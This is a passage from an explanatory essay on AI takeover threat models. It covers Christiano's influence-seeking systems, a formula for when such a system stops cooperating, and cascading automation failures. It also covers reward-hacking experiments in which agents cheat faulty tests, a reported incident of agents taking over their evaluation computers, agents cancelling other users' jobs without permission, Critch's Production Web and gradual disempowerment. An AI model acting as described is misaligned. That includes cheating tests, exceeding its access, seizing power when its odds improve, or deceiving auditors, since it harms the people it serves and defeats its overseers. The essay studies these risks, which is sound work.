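A related experiment is closer to the example of the two advisers in the health ministry. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models different documents about their intended values, then trained them on identical examples of good behaviour. The models could still end up with different values, because the examples were compatible with more than one set and the earlier documents determined which one a model adopted. Neither model sought influence, and the technique substantially reduced misbehaviour when the documents were good. But the result means that developers cannot infer a model's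 values from the examples it learned from.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study that compared how models behave in tests and in real use. The models, which often reason about the tests they are taking, heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Systems that behave well only under observation would be expected to do the opposite. Models that scored better in the tests also tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were still informative.

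This is good news about current models, but it wouldn't distinguish them from a patient influence-seeker, which would also behave well in real use. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher evhub (2025) considered most current language models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones. On Christiano's argument, those two views are consistent.

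### When cooperation stops paying

Christiano expected influence-seeking systems to stop cooperating once people could no longer recover from a widespread failure of automation. Until then, they gain more influence by cooperating, but afterwards they gain more by trying to control as much as they can of whatever follows the failure. He described this in words, but a simple formula makes the switch easier to see.

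Let C be the value to the system of continuing to cooperate, S the value of successfully taking power, and p the probability that an attempt would succeed. If a failed attempt is worth nothing, the system cooperates as long as

C > p × S

With C = 10 and S = 100, the turning point is p = 0.1. Suppose that p is 0.02 in ordinary times. An attempt is then worth 2, far less than 10, so the system goes on doing good work. Then a war or a natural disaster raises p to 0.15. An attempt is now worth 15, so the system tries to take power. Its goals have not changed, and nobody has altered it. People could not have predicted the attempt even from a perfect record of the system's past behaviour.

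The turning point depends heavily on the system's circumstances. If the system loses F when an attempt fails, it cooperates while C > pS − (1 − p)F, and the turning point becomes p = (C + F) ÷ (S + F).

| Circumstances | C | S | F | Turns when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 10 | 100 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Its developers will soon replace it | 1 | 100 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Failure would cost it something it values | 10 | 100 | 20 | 0.25 |
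| It already gets most of what it wants | 10 | 12 | 0 | 0.83 |

The last row is the hopeful case. As Bales pointed out, a system with limited aims may have little use for more power, and it would need to be almost certain of success before it tried to take power. The second row is a problem for developers because they replace their models every few months, and a system that expects to lose its influence soon has little reason to protect its reputation.

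Systems that try to take power before they have a good chance of succeeding could help people, though, because people would probably defeat them and learn from it. Christiano imagined an automated company that runs off with its customers' money, or an automated police force that seizes resources and resists when officials try to shut it down. Failures like these might lead governments to spend heavily on prevention.

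But he also warned that if people became good at stopping small failures, they might never see a medium-sized one, and so might not act until a failure was too large to survive. The formula also suggests that the systems people catch will tend to be those that turn against people early or misjudge their chances. If developers remove only those, the influence-seekers that remain will be the more patient ones.

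Among other simplifications, the formula treats the attempt as a single choice, when a system could also wait. If p is 0.15 today and likely to be 0.5 in a few years, a patient system might hold back even though it had passed its turning point. But in a crisis, waiting could mean missing the opportunity, which is one more reason to expect an attempt during a war or a serious cyberattack, as Christiano did.

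The formula also assumes a system with stable goals and a fairly accurate estimate of its own chances. Researchers still do not know whether today's models have such goals. So the formula describes what Christiano feared, but nobody has yet observed a system that fits it.

### How one failure makes the next likelier

People could usually cope with one system turning against them. Christiano was mainly worried about what he called correlated automation failure, in which many automated systems fail together because each failure helps to cause others.

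Suppose that five influence-seeking systems would turn against people when the chance of success reaches 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30 respectively. Whenever one turns, it keeps people busy and raises the chance of success for the others by 0.05. A shock that lifts the chance to 0.09 sets off none of them, but one that lifts it to 0.12 sets off the first system, which lifts it to 0.17 and sets off the second, and so on until all five have turned. They need no secret agreement, because each responds to the situation that the others have created.

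Small differences between the systems can stop the process. If the second system's turning point had been 0.18, only one system would have turned. But if all five were copies of the same model, they would probably have the same turning point and turn together.

Many of the systems that fail need not be seeking influence. A shock puts automated systems into conditions unlike those they were trained for, and some malfunction. Their malfunctions make conditions even stranger for the rest, and frightened people make mistakes too. So far, this might look like the collapse of any complicated system. Christiano thought the main difference would come afterwards, when the survivors would include powerful influence-seekers that people probably could not remove. He thought people could stay safe from this only through a large, and possibly very expensive, effort to depend less on machines that might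 fail.

Researchers can't test a collapse on that scale, but they can test whether one AI agent's misconduct makes misconduct by others more likely. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. Vaid told the agents not to write code to fit the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish. An agent could honestly fail the faulty test or report it, or it could cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected.

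Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file of their earlier work, which labelled code as accepted if it had passed the visible tests. The cheating rate was 94% among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat and 4% among those that saw only honest work.

Many agents cheated after seeing an earlier cheat, even when that cheat had been caught. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the file cheated as well. In another, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat, and 68% still did so when told in the file that auditors had later overturned the decision. If other AI systems behave like these agents, automated oversight could catch almost every offence and still fail to stop the behaviour from spreading.

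Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, this time without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

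These results support the idea that AI failures can spread without any plan, but they do not show influence-seeking. The agents copied a trick that worked, or that the shared file seemed to permit, and it gained them no lasting power. Telling agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests was enough to start some of them cheating. Of 68 agents told this and working alone, 30 cheated before they had seen any other agent do it.

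The spread also had clear limits. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem later in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no cheat. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so a restart removed most of the effect. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem followed the rule.

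Warnings from honest agents also helped if they came early enough. In one experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabeled cheat, but 82% cheated after the same warning when the file had marked the cheat as accepted. In the networks, warnings kept the cheating rate at 12% after three rounds.

The choice of model mattered most. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. About 16,000 of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, so Vaid's overall figures mostly describe that model. Claude models can also be susceptible, since Vaid cites a study in which an earlier one, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Still, mixing models with different weaknesses might stop a failure before it reached every agent in a network, as the gap between turning points did in the example above.

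### Orders that have no effect

Christiano also described how people could lose power this way without any visible disaster. As governments automate their armies, police forces and offices, leaders come to depend on a long chain of systems to carry out their decisions. One day a military commander gives an order and finds that the systems ignored it. The government panics and orders a strong response, but that response has to pass through the same systems.

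The p in the formula has risen a little with every task that people handed over, and no single event has pushed it past the turning point. The leaders still hold their offices and all their legal powers. They may have lost real control long before they discover it, because until then they had given only orders that the systems were willing to follow. A government could check for this by occasionally testing whether it can still replace a system or work without it. But a patient influence-seeker would have good reason to cooperate with such a test as long as people could still win.

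In a comment on the essay, Carl Shulman objected that Christiano's wording encouraged readers to mistake this quiet version for a harmless one. If the armies that matter are automated, whoever directs the machines can also use force, and people could no longer fight back even if they were united. The takeover would be bloodless only if the systems had no reason to use that force.

### What the July 2026 incident shows

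In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their own evaluation, in an incident that also involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Christiano discussed the incident in a series of lectures that November, published in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). The podcast 80,000 Hours summarises him as arguing that it followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, and differed mainly in that the agents did not treat people as obstacles or aim to take over completely.

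Those are large omissions, and the agents' over-eager pursuit of their task explains the incident better than influence-seeking of the kind Christiano described in 2019. A patient influence-seeker would have had strong reasons to behave well during a test, because it would have had almost no chance of gaining lasting power and would have lost the developers' trust by trying. It might have tried anyway if it misjudged its chances or expected OpenAI to replace it soon, but both explanations assume long-term goals, and the incident gives little reason to think the agents had any.

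The difference is only partly reassuring, because an agent that takes over computers to finish a task has still gained power that nobody meant it to have. It may have no further use for that power once a short task is over, but an open-ended task such as making money, as in Bales's example of a program, would give it a reason to keep going.

Christiano's case for worry now relies less on systems that hide their aims for years. As 80,000 Hours summarises it, current training produces models that seek high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Penalising the cheating sometimes teaches models to cheat more cleverly. Such a model could come to seek control over whatever determines its score, including the people who might lower it, without ever having planned to betray anyone.

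Christiano said in the lectures that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and some risk within six to 12 months. He also said he knew of no quantitative model or set of comparable past cases for estimating the probability. If he is right about the timing, people may not get the long period of useful work from AI that his essay described. The cheating and the July incident are better evidence that AI systems will overstep their limits than that they would try to keep power afterwards. An agent that kept its access after its task ended, or passed up an easy gain to stay trusted, would be stronger evidence of influence-seeking.

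## How could automated firms and agencies stop serving the people who own them?

People could also lose power to systems that never try to take it. The first part of *What failure looks like* describes companies, police forces and governments that use AI to pursue targets people have set as proxies for what they want. At first the targets work well enough. Owners receive profits, and citizens hear that crime is falling. But as the institutions get better at hitting the targets, they may gradually stop serving the targets' original purposes, until neither owners nor citizens have much say in what happens.

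### Getting what people can measure

Flint argued that people can improve almost anything they can tinker with. But they need to be able to tell which version did better, so they improve a system only in ways that somebody can measure. Christiano's example is a campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice. The campaigner can test different messages and use the results to predict what will sway Bob. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants is much harder. The effects of an election take years to appear, and Bob may not be sure what he wants, so trial and error is little use and the helper has to understand the question.

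Christiano also says that raising someone's reported satisfaction is easier than helping them live a good life, and that increasing their wealth on paper is easier than increasing their real control over resources. Institutions already tend to favour the easier goal in each case. AI would widen the gap because it can try far more strategies than people can.

In a hypothetical town, victims report 80 of the 100 crimes that happen each year. The police let an AI system choose between two programmes and reward it for reducing the number of reports.

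| Programme | Crimes | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 100 | 80 |
| Better policing | 90 | 72 |
| Discouraging victims from reporting | 100 | 60 |

Suppose a city wants less crime and sets up an automated police agency to minimize the number of reported crimes. Better policing would prevent ten crimes, eight of which victims would have reported, so reports would fall by eight. Discouraging victims from reporting would prevent no crimes but cut reports by 20, so the system would choose to discourage victims.

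A less capable system might have served the town better. If it could only compare patrol routes, it would never have found the second programme, and it would have prevented ten crimes. Reports are a good measure of crime as long as they can only be changed by changing the amount of crime. A more powerful search finds other ways to change them, so the town ends up with better official figures but more crime than it would have had with the weaker system.

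The town could switch to an anonymous survey of residents, which would again make better policing the best way to score well. This would work until the system learned to influence the survey, perhaps by persuading people that what happened to them was not a crime. The town would then need another measure.

Christiano expected the same thing to happen across society. Companies that pursue profit would at first serve their customers, but eventually they would manipulate them, capture regulators, extort and steal. Politicians would pass laws that seemed to solve problems, while voters became less able to see what the problems were. Investors would nominally gain power as the companies they owned shares in became more profitable. But when they tried to use the money to change the world, their advisers would have learned to make them feel that they were succeeding, whether or not they were.

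For a while, people could notice these problems and fix them. Eventually the fixes would become too complicated for people to make unaided, and they would hand the work to AI systems with measurable targets of their own. A state that tried to slow down would fall behind economically and militarily. Most people might never agree that something had gone wrong, because they really would be getting richer, and corporate lobbying and self-serving officials are nothing new. Christiano expected reasonable people to disagree about whether the AI systems' goals were much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

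The police example leaves out everyone who might object. A police chief could veto the second programme, and a journalist could interview the victims. Christiano's argument depends on such people eventually losing the ability to tell what is going on.

### How the fixes could run out

In April 2021 Christiano published a longer story in which people respond sensibly to every problem they find and still lose control. AI systems run factories, warehouses and construction sites, choose investments and help buy weapons. The work soon becomes too complicated for people to follow, so they judge it by results, such as whether shareholders get paid and whether cities survive simulated wars.

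In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano argues that people would lose track of what AI systems are doing, partly because the systems would think quickly, there would be very many of them, and each would have processed far more data about its field than any person. Today, people who apply AI to a new field often have to understand that field quite well, but AI could take over that work too.

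Some of the systems in the story cheat, and people find a remedy each time.

| What goes wrong | What people do about it |
|---|---|
| A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, which looks profitable for months | They penalise advisers heavily for any fraud that comes to light later |
| A factory colludes with its auditors to report output that earned no money | They score factories on the corrected accounts and add a penalty |
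| In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city and falsify the reports coming out of it | They check the reports against satellites and other sources |
| Drones could steal and extort without anyone being able to trace their owners | They require surveillance and records that make somebody liable for each attack |

The remedies stop systems from attempting any deception that people would eventually discover, but a deception that nobody ever discovers is still rewarded as much as honest work. Systems have few opportunities for such deception while people understand the factories, the accounts and the cameras. They have more as AI systems come to design and build all of these.

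People know about the danger and ask for warnings. They train some AI auditors to be sceptical, but these always report a problem and can never demonstrate it in terms people understand, while the other auditors always report that everything is fine. Any country could shut down its automated factories, but it would become militarily irrelevant unless its rivals did the same. People are also healthier and happier by every measure they have.

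In the end, the systems disable the sensors, seize the data centres and replace the data that determines their scores with data that will always be favourable. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. This is a violent takeover by systems that were trying to make the records look good, which is roughly what people had trained them to do. Unlike the patient influence-seekers in the second part of Christiano's essay, they never had a secret goal.

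Christiano wrote that his story differs from what he expected in that alignment is harder, society handles AI more competently and the outcome is worse. He put the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. He also left out most of the help that AI might give with alignment. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, he guessed that failure to align AI would make the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation, a figure that accounts for the chance that people succeed in aligning it.

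The last step, in which every safeguard fails, is the most doubtful. It requires AI systems to get better at hiding deception faster than people, with AI's help, get better at detecting it. Christiano's 2026 lectures offer some support for this, since penalties for cheating already sometimes teach models to cheat more cleverly. But those cases involve individual models, and their developers caught the cheating.

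### The Production Web

Critch's "Production Web" ends in much the same way, but he puts more of the blame on competition. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* tells the story, along with a faster version called the flash economy. Critch and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, published a revised version in *TASRA* (2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI.

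The slow story begins with software that reads a company's accounts, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions to its managers. Managers soon find that the software can manage their staff directly, and some companies automate even the chief executive. Companies that automate less start to lose business.

The most automated companies can also negotiate faster, so they prefer to deal with one another. Some of them form a group that spans materials, property, construction and utilities and includes manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. One company develops a version of the software that can do engineering, including upgrading the management software. Within a few years, nearly all the workers have left with generous retirement packages. In the revised version of the scenario, the average quality of life improves in almost every country during this period.

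Together, these companies can now supply all their own needs. They no longer have human building-blocks, in Flint's sense, so people cannot stop them by refusing to work.

Regulators cannot follow what the companies are doing. The companies settle their debts in digital currencies because banks are too slow, and these currencies leave no records that people can read. Board members cannot tell whether their own companies are serving people or merely keeping them content. The courts are little help because competition law focuses on harm to consumers, and consumers are getting excellent goods at very low prices.

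The story then ends as the flash economy does, though more slowly. The companies' facilities are too well defended and too necessary to shut down, and the companies no longer have any reason to please people. Critch and Russell think the best remaining option would be a planned shutdown followed by decades of hardship and possibly famine.

Critch and Russell support parts of the story with comparisons. In the "flash crash" of 2010, unplanned interactions between many companies' trading programs wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes, though people were able to reverse the damage. Oil and tobacco companies have resisted regulation for years. Some ants that feed on acacia trees lose the ability to digest anything else, so they end up protecting the trees they depend on.

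The oil industry is perhaps the better of these comparisons, because it shows that governments can find an industry very hard to restrain even when they know it does harm. But oil companies have millions of customers, workers and shareholders who want them to continue. An industry that had stopped benefiting people would lose much of that support. It would have to rely on force or on people's dependence on it, and these comparisons don't show that it would have enough of either.

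### Why it might not matter who automates first

Critch wrote several versions of the story to illustrate what he calls a robust agent-agnostic process. Such a process is robust because it tends to continue even when someone interferes with one of the participants, and agent-agnostic because it does not much matter which participant carries out which step. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and that person catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but they all arrive at the restaurant.

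All three versions of the Production Web end with human extinction. In the first, companies automate management before engineering. In the second, programmers automate their own work first, and one company later develops software that makes management decisions. In the third, banks automate to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports on how each company's spending benefits society. Some countries then relax their rules to attract automated companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries have to follow or lose importance.

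They share a pressure to produce more. Critch compared this to a control loop, which corrects departures from a set course, as a thermostat does. A company that keeps its human managers loses customers to its competitors, and a bank that refuses to automate loses business to other banks. So shutting down a particular company, or making its AI safer, might change very little. Critch thought people would also have to reduce the pressure itself, for example through agreements that let companies compete less fiercely. He did not think all such processes were bad, and he supported a proposal for private regulators to compete with one another so that regulation could keep pace with technology.

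The three versions explain the idea well, but they are not evidence for it, because Critch chose all three endings. One reviewer considered the post among the most important on the subject but still found some of its assumptions unconvincing. Critch assumes that much of the economy always adopts the most efficient method available, but large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers sometimes rebel. Many such exceptions would slow the process and might stop it. Another reviewer thought that most of the danger comes from AI systems with goals of their own, and that the post draws attention away from that danger.

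### Where would the profits go?

Christiano raised a different objection in the comments. A company whose AI is aligned with its shareholders would also automate, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as it could. Competition explains why it would produce so much, but the shareholders would own the output and could ask for food, clean water or a safer way of doing business. If oxygen were running out, an aligned system would work as hard to secure it as it had to build factories. An aligned chief executive would also warn the board about where things were heading. Christiano therefore asked at what point the company's resources would be used against its owners' interests.

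Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree and that owners might give some of it up. In his account, an automated chief executive at first meets the board regularly to check that its decisions are what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to skip them. The system warns that its decisions will then fit the board's wishes less well, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but the boards cannot reach an agreement, partly because competition law restricts agreements between competitors.

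This is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best choice leaves everyone worse off. Here are some invented returns for the owners of a company with one rival.

| | Rival keeps the meetings | Rival drops the meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps the meetings | 10 | 4 |
| Company drops the meetings | 12 | 6 |

Whatever the rival does, the owners gain 2 by dropping the meetings. If both boards reason this way, each group of owners gets 6 when it could have had 10.

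The table supports Critch's claim that sensible owners could choose to have less control. But the owners in the table still receive 6. They would end up with nothing, as Critch describes, only if the losses kept growing and the boards could not bring the meetings back. Critch pointed out that errors can accumulate, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. That calculation assumes that every small error compounds and nobody corrects any of them, so it does not apply if an honest system helps to correct its own errors.

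Christiano replied that the system Critch described was misaligned. A system that keeps the board happy from day to day while moving further from what the board wants, or that does not return the owners' money when they ask for it, is failing in the way alignment researchers are trying to prevent. The dispute is partly about what counts as "misaligned", but it also affects what people should work on. If Christiano is right, making individual systems do what their owners want would prevent most of the danger. If Critch is right, companies will do this well enough to sell their systems without much outside help, and the neglected problem is how to stop owners from giving up their own control to compete.

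They also disagreed about how much a company would lose by looking after people. Christiano thought the cost was far too small to decide the competition. An owner might reinvest 95% of their income and spend the rest on human needs, while the average owner reinvests 99%. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share reinvested, by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, this owner is 10,000^(0.95/0.99), or about 6,900, times richer. Their share of the economy has fallen by about 31%. Christiano roughly estimated that the share would fall by half, but his point holds with either number, since 6,900 times the original wealth would pay for a great deal of food and clean water.

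Critch thought the danger lay in what owners would invest in, because people who want more influence might find that the easiest way to get it is to fund or copy organisations that pursue only growth. Such organisations would then multiply, and they might cooperate easily because they all have the same simple goal. Christiano doubted that they would cooperate this way. He argued that an American manufacturer that shared its methods freely with a Chinese one would do worse than one that sold them, so competition should favour the seller. He seems right about that example, and Critch did not explain in detail why companies that compete for profit would help one another at their owners' expense.

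Carl Shulman, who joined the discussion, thought governments would step in. A few powerful states control most of the world's wealth and nearly all of its advanced computing, and they already restrain companies for reasons much less serious than extinction. Honest AI advisers would tell these states what was coming. Shulman accepted that this might fail if AI allowed small companies or countries to match the great powers before those powers acted.

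Critch's story comes true only if oversight is so expensive that firms win business by dropping it, agreements to keep it fail, and the damage becomes irreversible before owners or governments respond. Christiano's view depends on systems that stay faithful when nobody is checking them, and on governments that can act on an honest warning. Another commenter suggested that much depends on how much work each check takes. Institutions might be able to keep checking a system indefinitely if a small team can do it in a couple of days, but a system that takes nearly as much work to check as it took to train was probably never very well aligned.

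Christiano has the stronger argument about owners, because an AI that can no longer be made to pay its shareholders is hard to call aligned with them. But most people own few or no shares, and an automated company could serve its owners perfectly while harming everyone else. Critch later relied more on this possibility. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, written in 2024, he expected 1% to 10% of people to willingly tolerate an economy that was replacing humanity, and their share of power to grow. These people would not have to be deceived, and the rest of the population would have to stop them, possibly after losing the wages and taxes that once gave it influence. Critch wanted health care and other industries that look after people to gain a large share of the benefits of AI, so that powerful companies would have a commercial interest in keeping people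 alive.

### Agents that serve different people

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tests one part of this dispute in a small-scale experiment. It compares a single AI agent that serves a whole group of users with a team in which each user has their own agent. The experiment used five leading models and 77 scenarios in which the users wanted different things from a shared resource. In one set, for example, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their work. These are the average results for one model, Claude Opus 5, when the agents in a team could message each other.

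| Shared resource | Measure of success | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of completed work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for adding code to a software release | Value of the code added in time, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

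In a fourth set of scenarios, the agents arranged group meals and trips, and one user made a special request. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as a team did.

These results support Critch on an important point, that agents that can each do their own user's task may still produce a poor result for the group. A developer who tested the agents one at a time might never find out. Larger groups had more trouble. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from 4 agents to 16, the proportion of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything at all fell from 66% to 10%.

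But these were mostly failures of organisation. None of the agents was giving up oversight to beat a competitor, as happens in Critch's story. When the agents arranged meals and trips, someone had nearly always sent the special request to the agent that placed the final order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent ordered before the message reached it. In the clinic, agents often had all the facts about an urgent patient and offered a later appointment anyway.

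Some of the behaviour was closer to ruthless competition. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' computing jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Claude Opus 5 agents never did. Runs in which this happened usually produced more value overall. In more than half of the Claude teams' runs, agents arranging meals and trips made unsupported claims about people, according to an AI judge whose verdicts the researchers did not check against human ones. Christiano could fairly call this behaviour ordinary misalignment.

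The failures were often easy to repair, which counts against the idea of a robust process. Three extra instructions raised the clinic team's success rate from 71% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%. Blocking any order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of the failed Opus 5 runs, while rerunning them without this change fixed 46%. Adding a team leader told to maximise the total value helped groups of four or eight share the computing budget better than the single agent did.

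However, the researchers wrote these rules and gave them to every agent in the team. Nobody could win customers by ignoring the rules, and no user could replace a considerate agent with a more aggressive one. Critch's process depends on that kind of competition, so the experiment doesn't test his main claim. Paliskara and colleagues also point out that groups of agents may have no leader when they form on their own. A government is the closest thing competing companies have to a leader, and it would have to understand what the companies were doing and be willing to risk losing business to countries with looser rules.

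## What happens to people's power when economies and states no longer need them?

A government needs some reason to restrain companies for people's sake. Today it has several, because people vote, pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could remove most of these reasons. Their title refers to a slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, the state and culture. This can happen even if no AI system seeks power or disobeys its owner.

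Their argument has six claims. First, large systems such as economies and governments serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they always will. Second, people keep these systems useful both deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and without trying, because the systems need human labour and thought. Third, people will have less of both kinds of influence over a system that needs them less, so its results may drift away from what they want.

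Fourth, where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI will pursue the reward more effectively than people did, as with the automated police agency that discouraged victims from reporting crimes. Fifth, trouble in one system spreads to others, for example when companies spend their profits on lobbying. Sixth, if several systems drift away from serving people at the same time, people could lose their power and perhaps their ability to feed themselves.

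The unintended influence in the second claim is important but easy to overlook, because nobody has ever seen a society without it. States have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide even while they depended on people. But a state that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed, because it had no other source of workers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI would remove this limit.

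### The economy

Somebody who wants a coffee can buy one because farmers, agricultural scientists, lorry drivers and baristas work to supply it, mostly for their own benefit. The customer can pay because other people want the customer's work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and Kulveit and colleagues estimate that around 60% of the economy has gone to paying for labour for over a century. Most production is therefore done by people and for people, though nobody planned this.

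Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to work that the machines could not do. AI might be able to do the new work as well. Companies can copy an AI system for the cost of the computers that run it, and they pay no minimum wage or social security contributions for it. A company that insisted on human staff would lose business, as companies do in Critch's Production Web. Expectations could speed up the change, because if students think AI will soon do a job, fewer of them will train for it, giving employers even more reason to buy AI.

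Wages might rise at first. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages grow while AI takes over some of the work, then collapse before AI can do all of it. Workers would then have a period of gain like the one Flint described, but their rising pay would be weak evidence that wages would stay high.

### Richer but less powerful

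The loss could be relative or absolute. In a relative loss, people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking share of the economy. In an absolute loss, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is wealthy.

A relative loss could become an absolute one. In an invented example, an economy at first produces 100 and people receive all of it. AI then raises output to 1,000, but people's income rises only to 150, so their share falls to 15%.

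| | Total output | People's income | People's share | Land and energy their income could buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 100 | 100% | 100 units |
| After AI, at the old prices | 1,000 | 150 | 15% | 150 units |
| After AI, when land and energy cost four times as much | 1,000 | 150 | 15% | 37.5 units |

In the second row, people are 50% richer and have little reason to complain. But they now control only 15% of output, and the rest might go into computing centres that serve no human purpose. In the third row, those computing centres compete with people for land and energy, and the price rises fourfold. People's income of 150 now buys only 37.5 units, while their original income of 100 bought 100.

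How much this hurts people depends on the prices of the other things they buy. Suppose they used to earn 100 and spent 30 on land and energy, mostly through rent, food and heating, and 70 on everything else. They now earn 150, but the same land and energy costs 120, which leaves 30. If AI has made everything else 60% cheaper, those other goods cost 28, and people can just afford their old way of life. But if the price of land and energy rises more than fivefold, the same amount costs more than their entire income, and they can't afford it however cheap films, software and other goods become.

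The example treats people only as buyers. Anyone who owned land would gain from the higher price, so how much people lose depends heavily on who owns the things that stay scarce.

### Letting AI decide

People could also keep their income but lose influence over the economy, because AI might choose how to invest and spend the money. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* argues more generally that AI systems become much better than people at making decisions, or just faster or cheaper, so people give them most of the decisions for which competence matters. Capable systems may also manoeuvre their way into decisions nobody meant to give them. It concludes that once AI makes most decisions, people no longer control the future, and the future goes badly by human standards.

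The main objection is that people already use software that far outperforms them at particular tasks without losing power to it. Drivers who follow every turn a navigation app gives them, for example, still choose their destination.

This division of labour could become expensive to maintain. In a scenario from 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, the first leaders to adopt AI benefit from it. A financial firm's trading systems beat human traders, politicians win elections with the help of AI advisers, and their competitors copy them. Later, a company's board tries to change direction against its AI's advice, and the share price plummets because the AI's strategy was better. The board can still overrule the AI, but the company suffers badly whenever it does.

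Delegation might also be good for people. Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that refusing to hand control to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake because human decision-makers are often selfish and incompetent. He compares keeping them in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. But people may struggle to tell which AIs to trust. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, whom AI Impacts quotes, compares people to an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, but cannot tell from interviews or references which applicants are honest.

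Both comparisons seem fair. The child is too inexperienced to run the company, and that inexperience also makes it hard to choose someone who should. People can therefore delegate safely only to the extent that they can check whether a system is aligned, and the evidence on alignment training suggests that they cannot yet check this very well.

### The state

States need people for tax revenue, labour and military service. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this need helped make states more responsive to their citizens. Governments that wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even dictatorships invested in education for economic reasons, and in South Korea and Taiwan this helped bring about democracy two generations later.

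If most tax revenue came from AI companies, a government would lose less by neglecting its citizens. It might also need fewer officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders or pass on complaints. These changes would make a sudden seizure of power easier and could also change how an elected government behaves.

In a relative loss of power, public services might improve, crime and petty corruption could fall, and elections could continue. But politicians would rely on AI to recommend laws, write them and even explain existing ones. A citizen who objected to a decision might find no official who understood it. In an absolute loss, people would no longer be able to understand the law without AI's help, and the state would treat them as a nuisance or a threat.

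Some states already depend little on taxing their citizens because they live on income from oil or minerals. Political scientists call them rentier states. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that AI could put rich countries in a similar position. It argues that powerful organisations look after people because people bring in money or could threaten their hold on power. A state builds schools partly because educated workers pay more tax. A technology company offers free meals and laundry because its engineers could leave.

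A few companies and states would control advanced AI, as they do oil, and could earn a great deal from it without employing many people. Unlike oil, AI would not run out, so its owners would have less reason to develop other industries. Drago and Laine also argue that even if parents want human teachers, a state that gains nothing from educated workers has less reason to pay for schools. This is their answer to the common objection that people will always want some human workers.

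One suggestion is to watch where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

Norway is also the best-known counterexample. Its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, and its people are among the best off in the world. Drago and Laine accept that good institutions can overcome the resource curse, but point out that Norway was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil. They cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not.

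Comparing Oman with Equatorial Guinea is more useful than comparing Norway with poor oil states, which differ from Norway in too many ways. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had an autocrat who had ruled since the 1970s. Child deaths per thousand births in Oman fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose work Drago and Laine draw on, argue that rulers in states like Oman provide generous welfare because they fear revolt.

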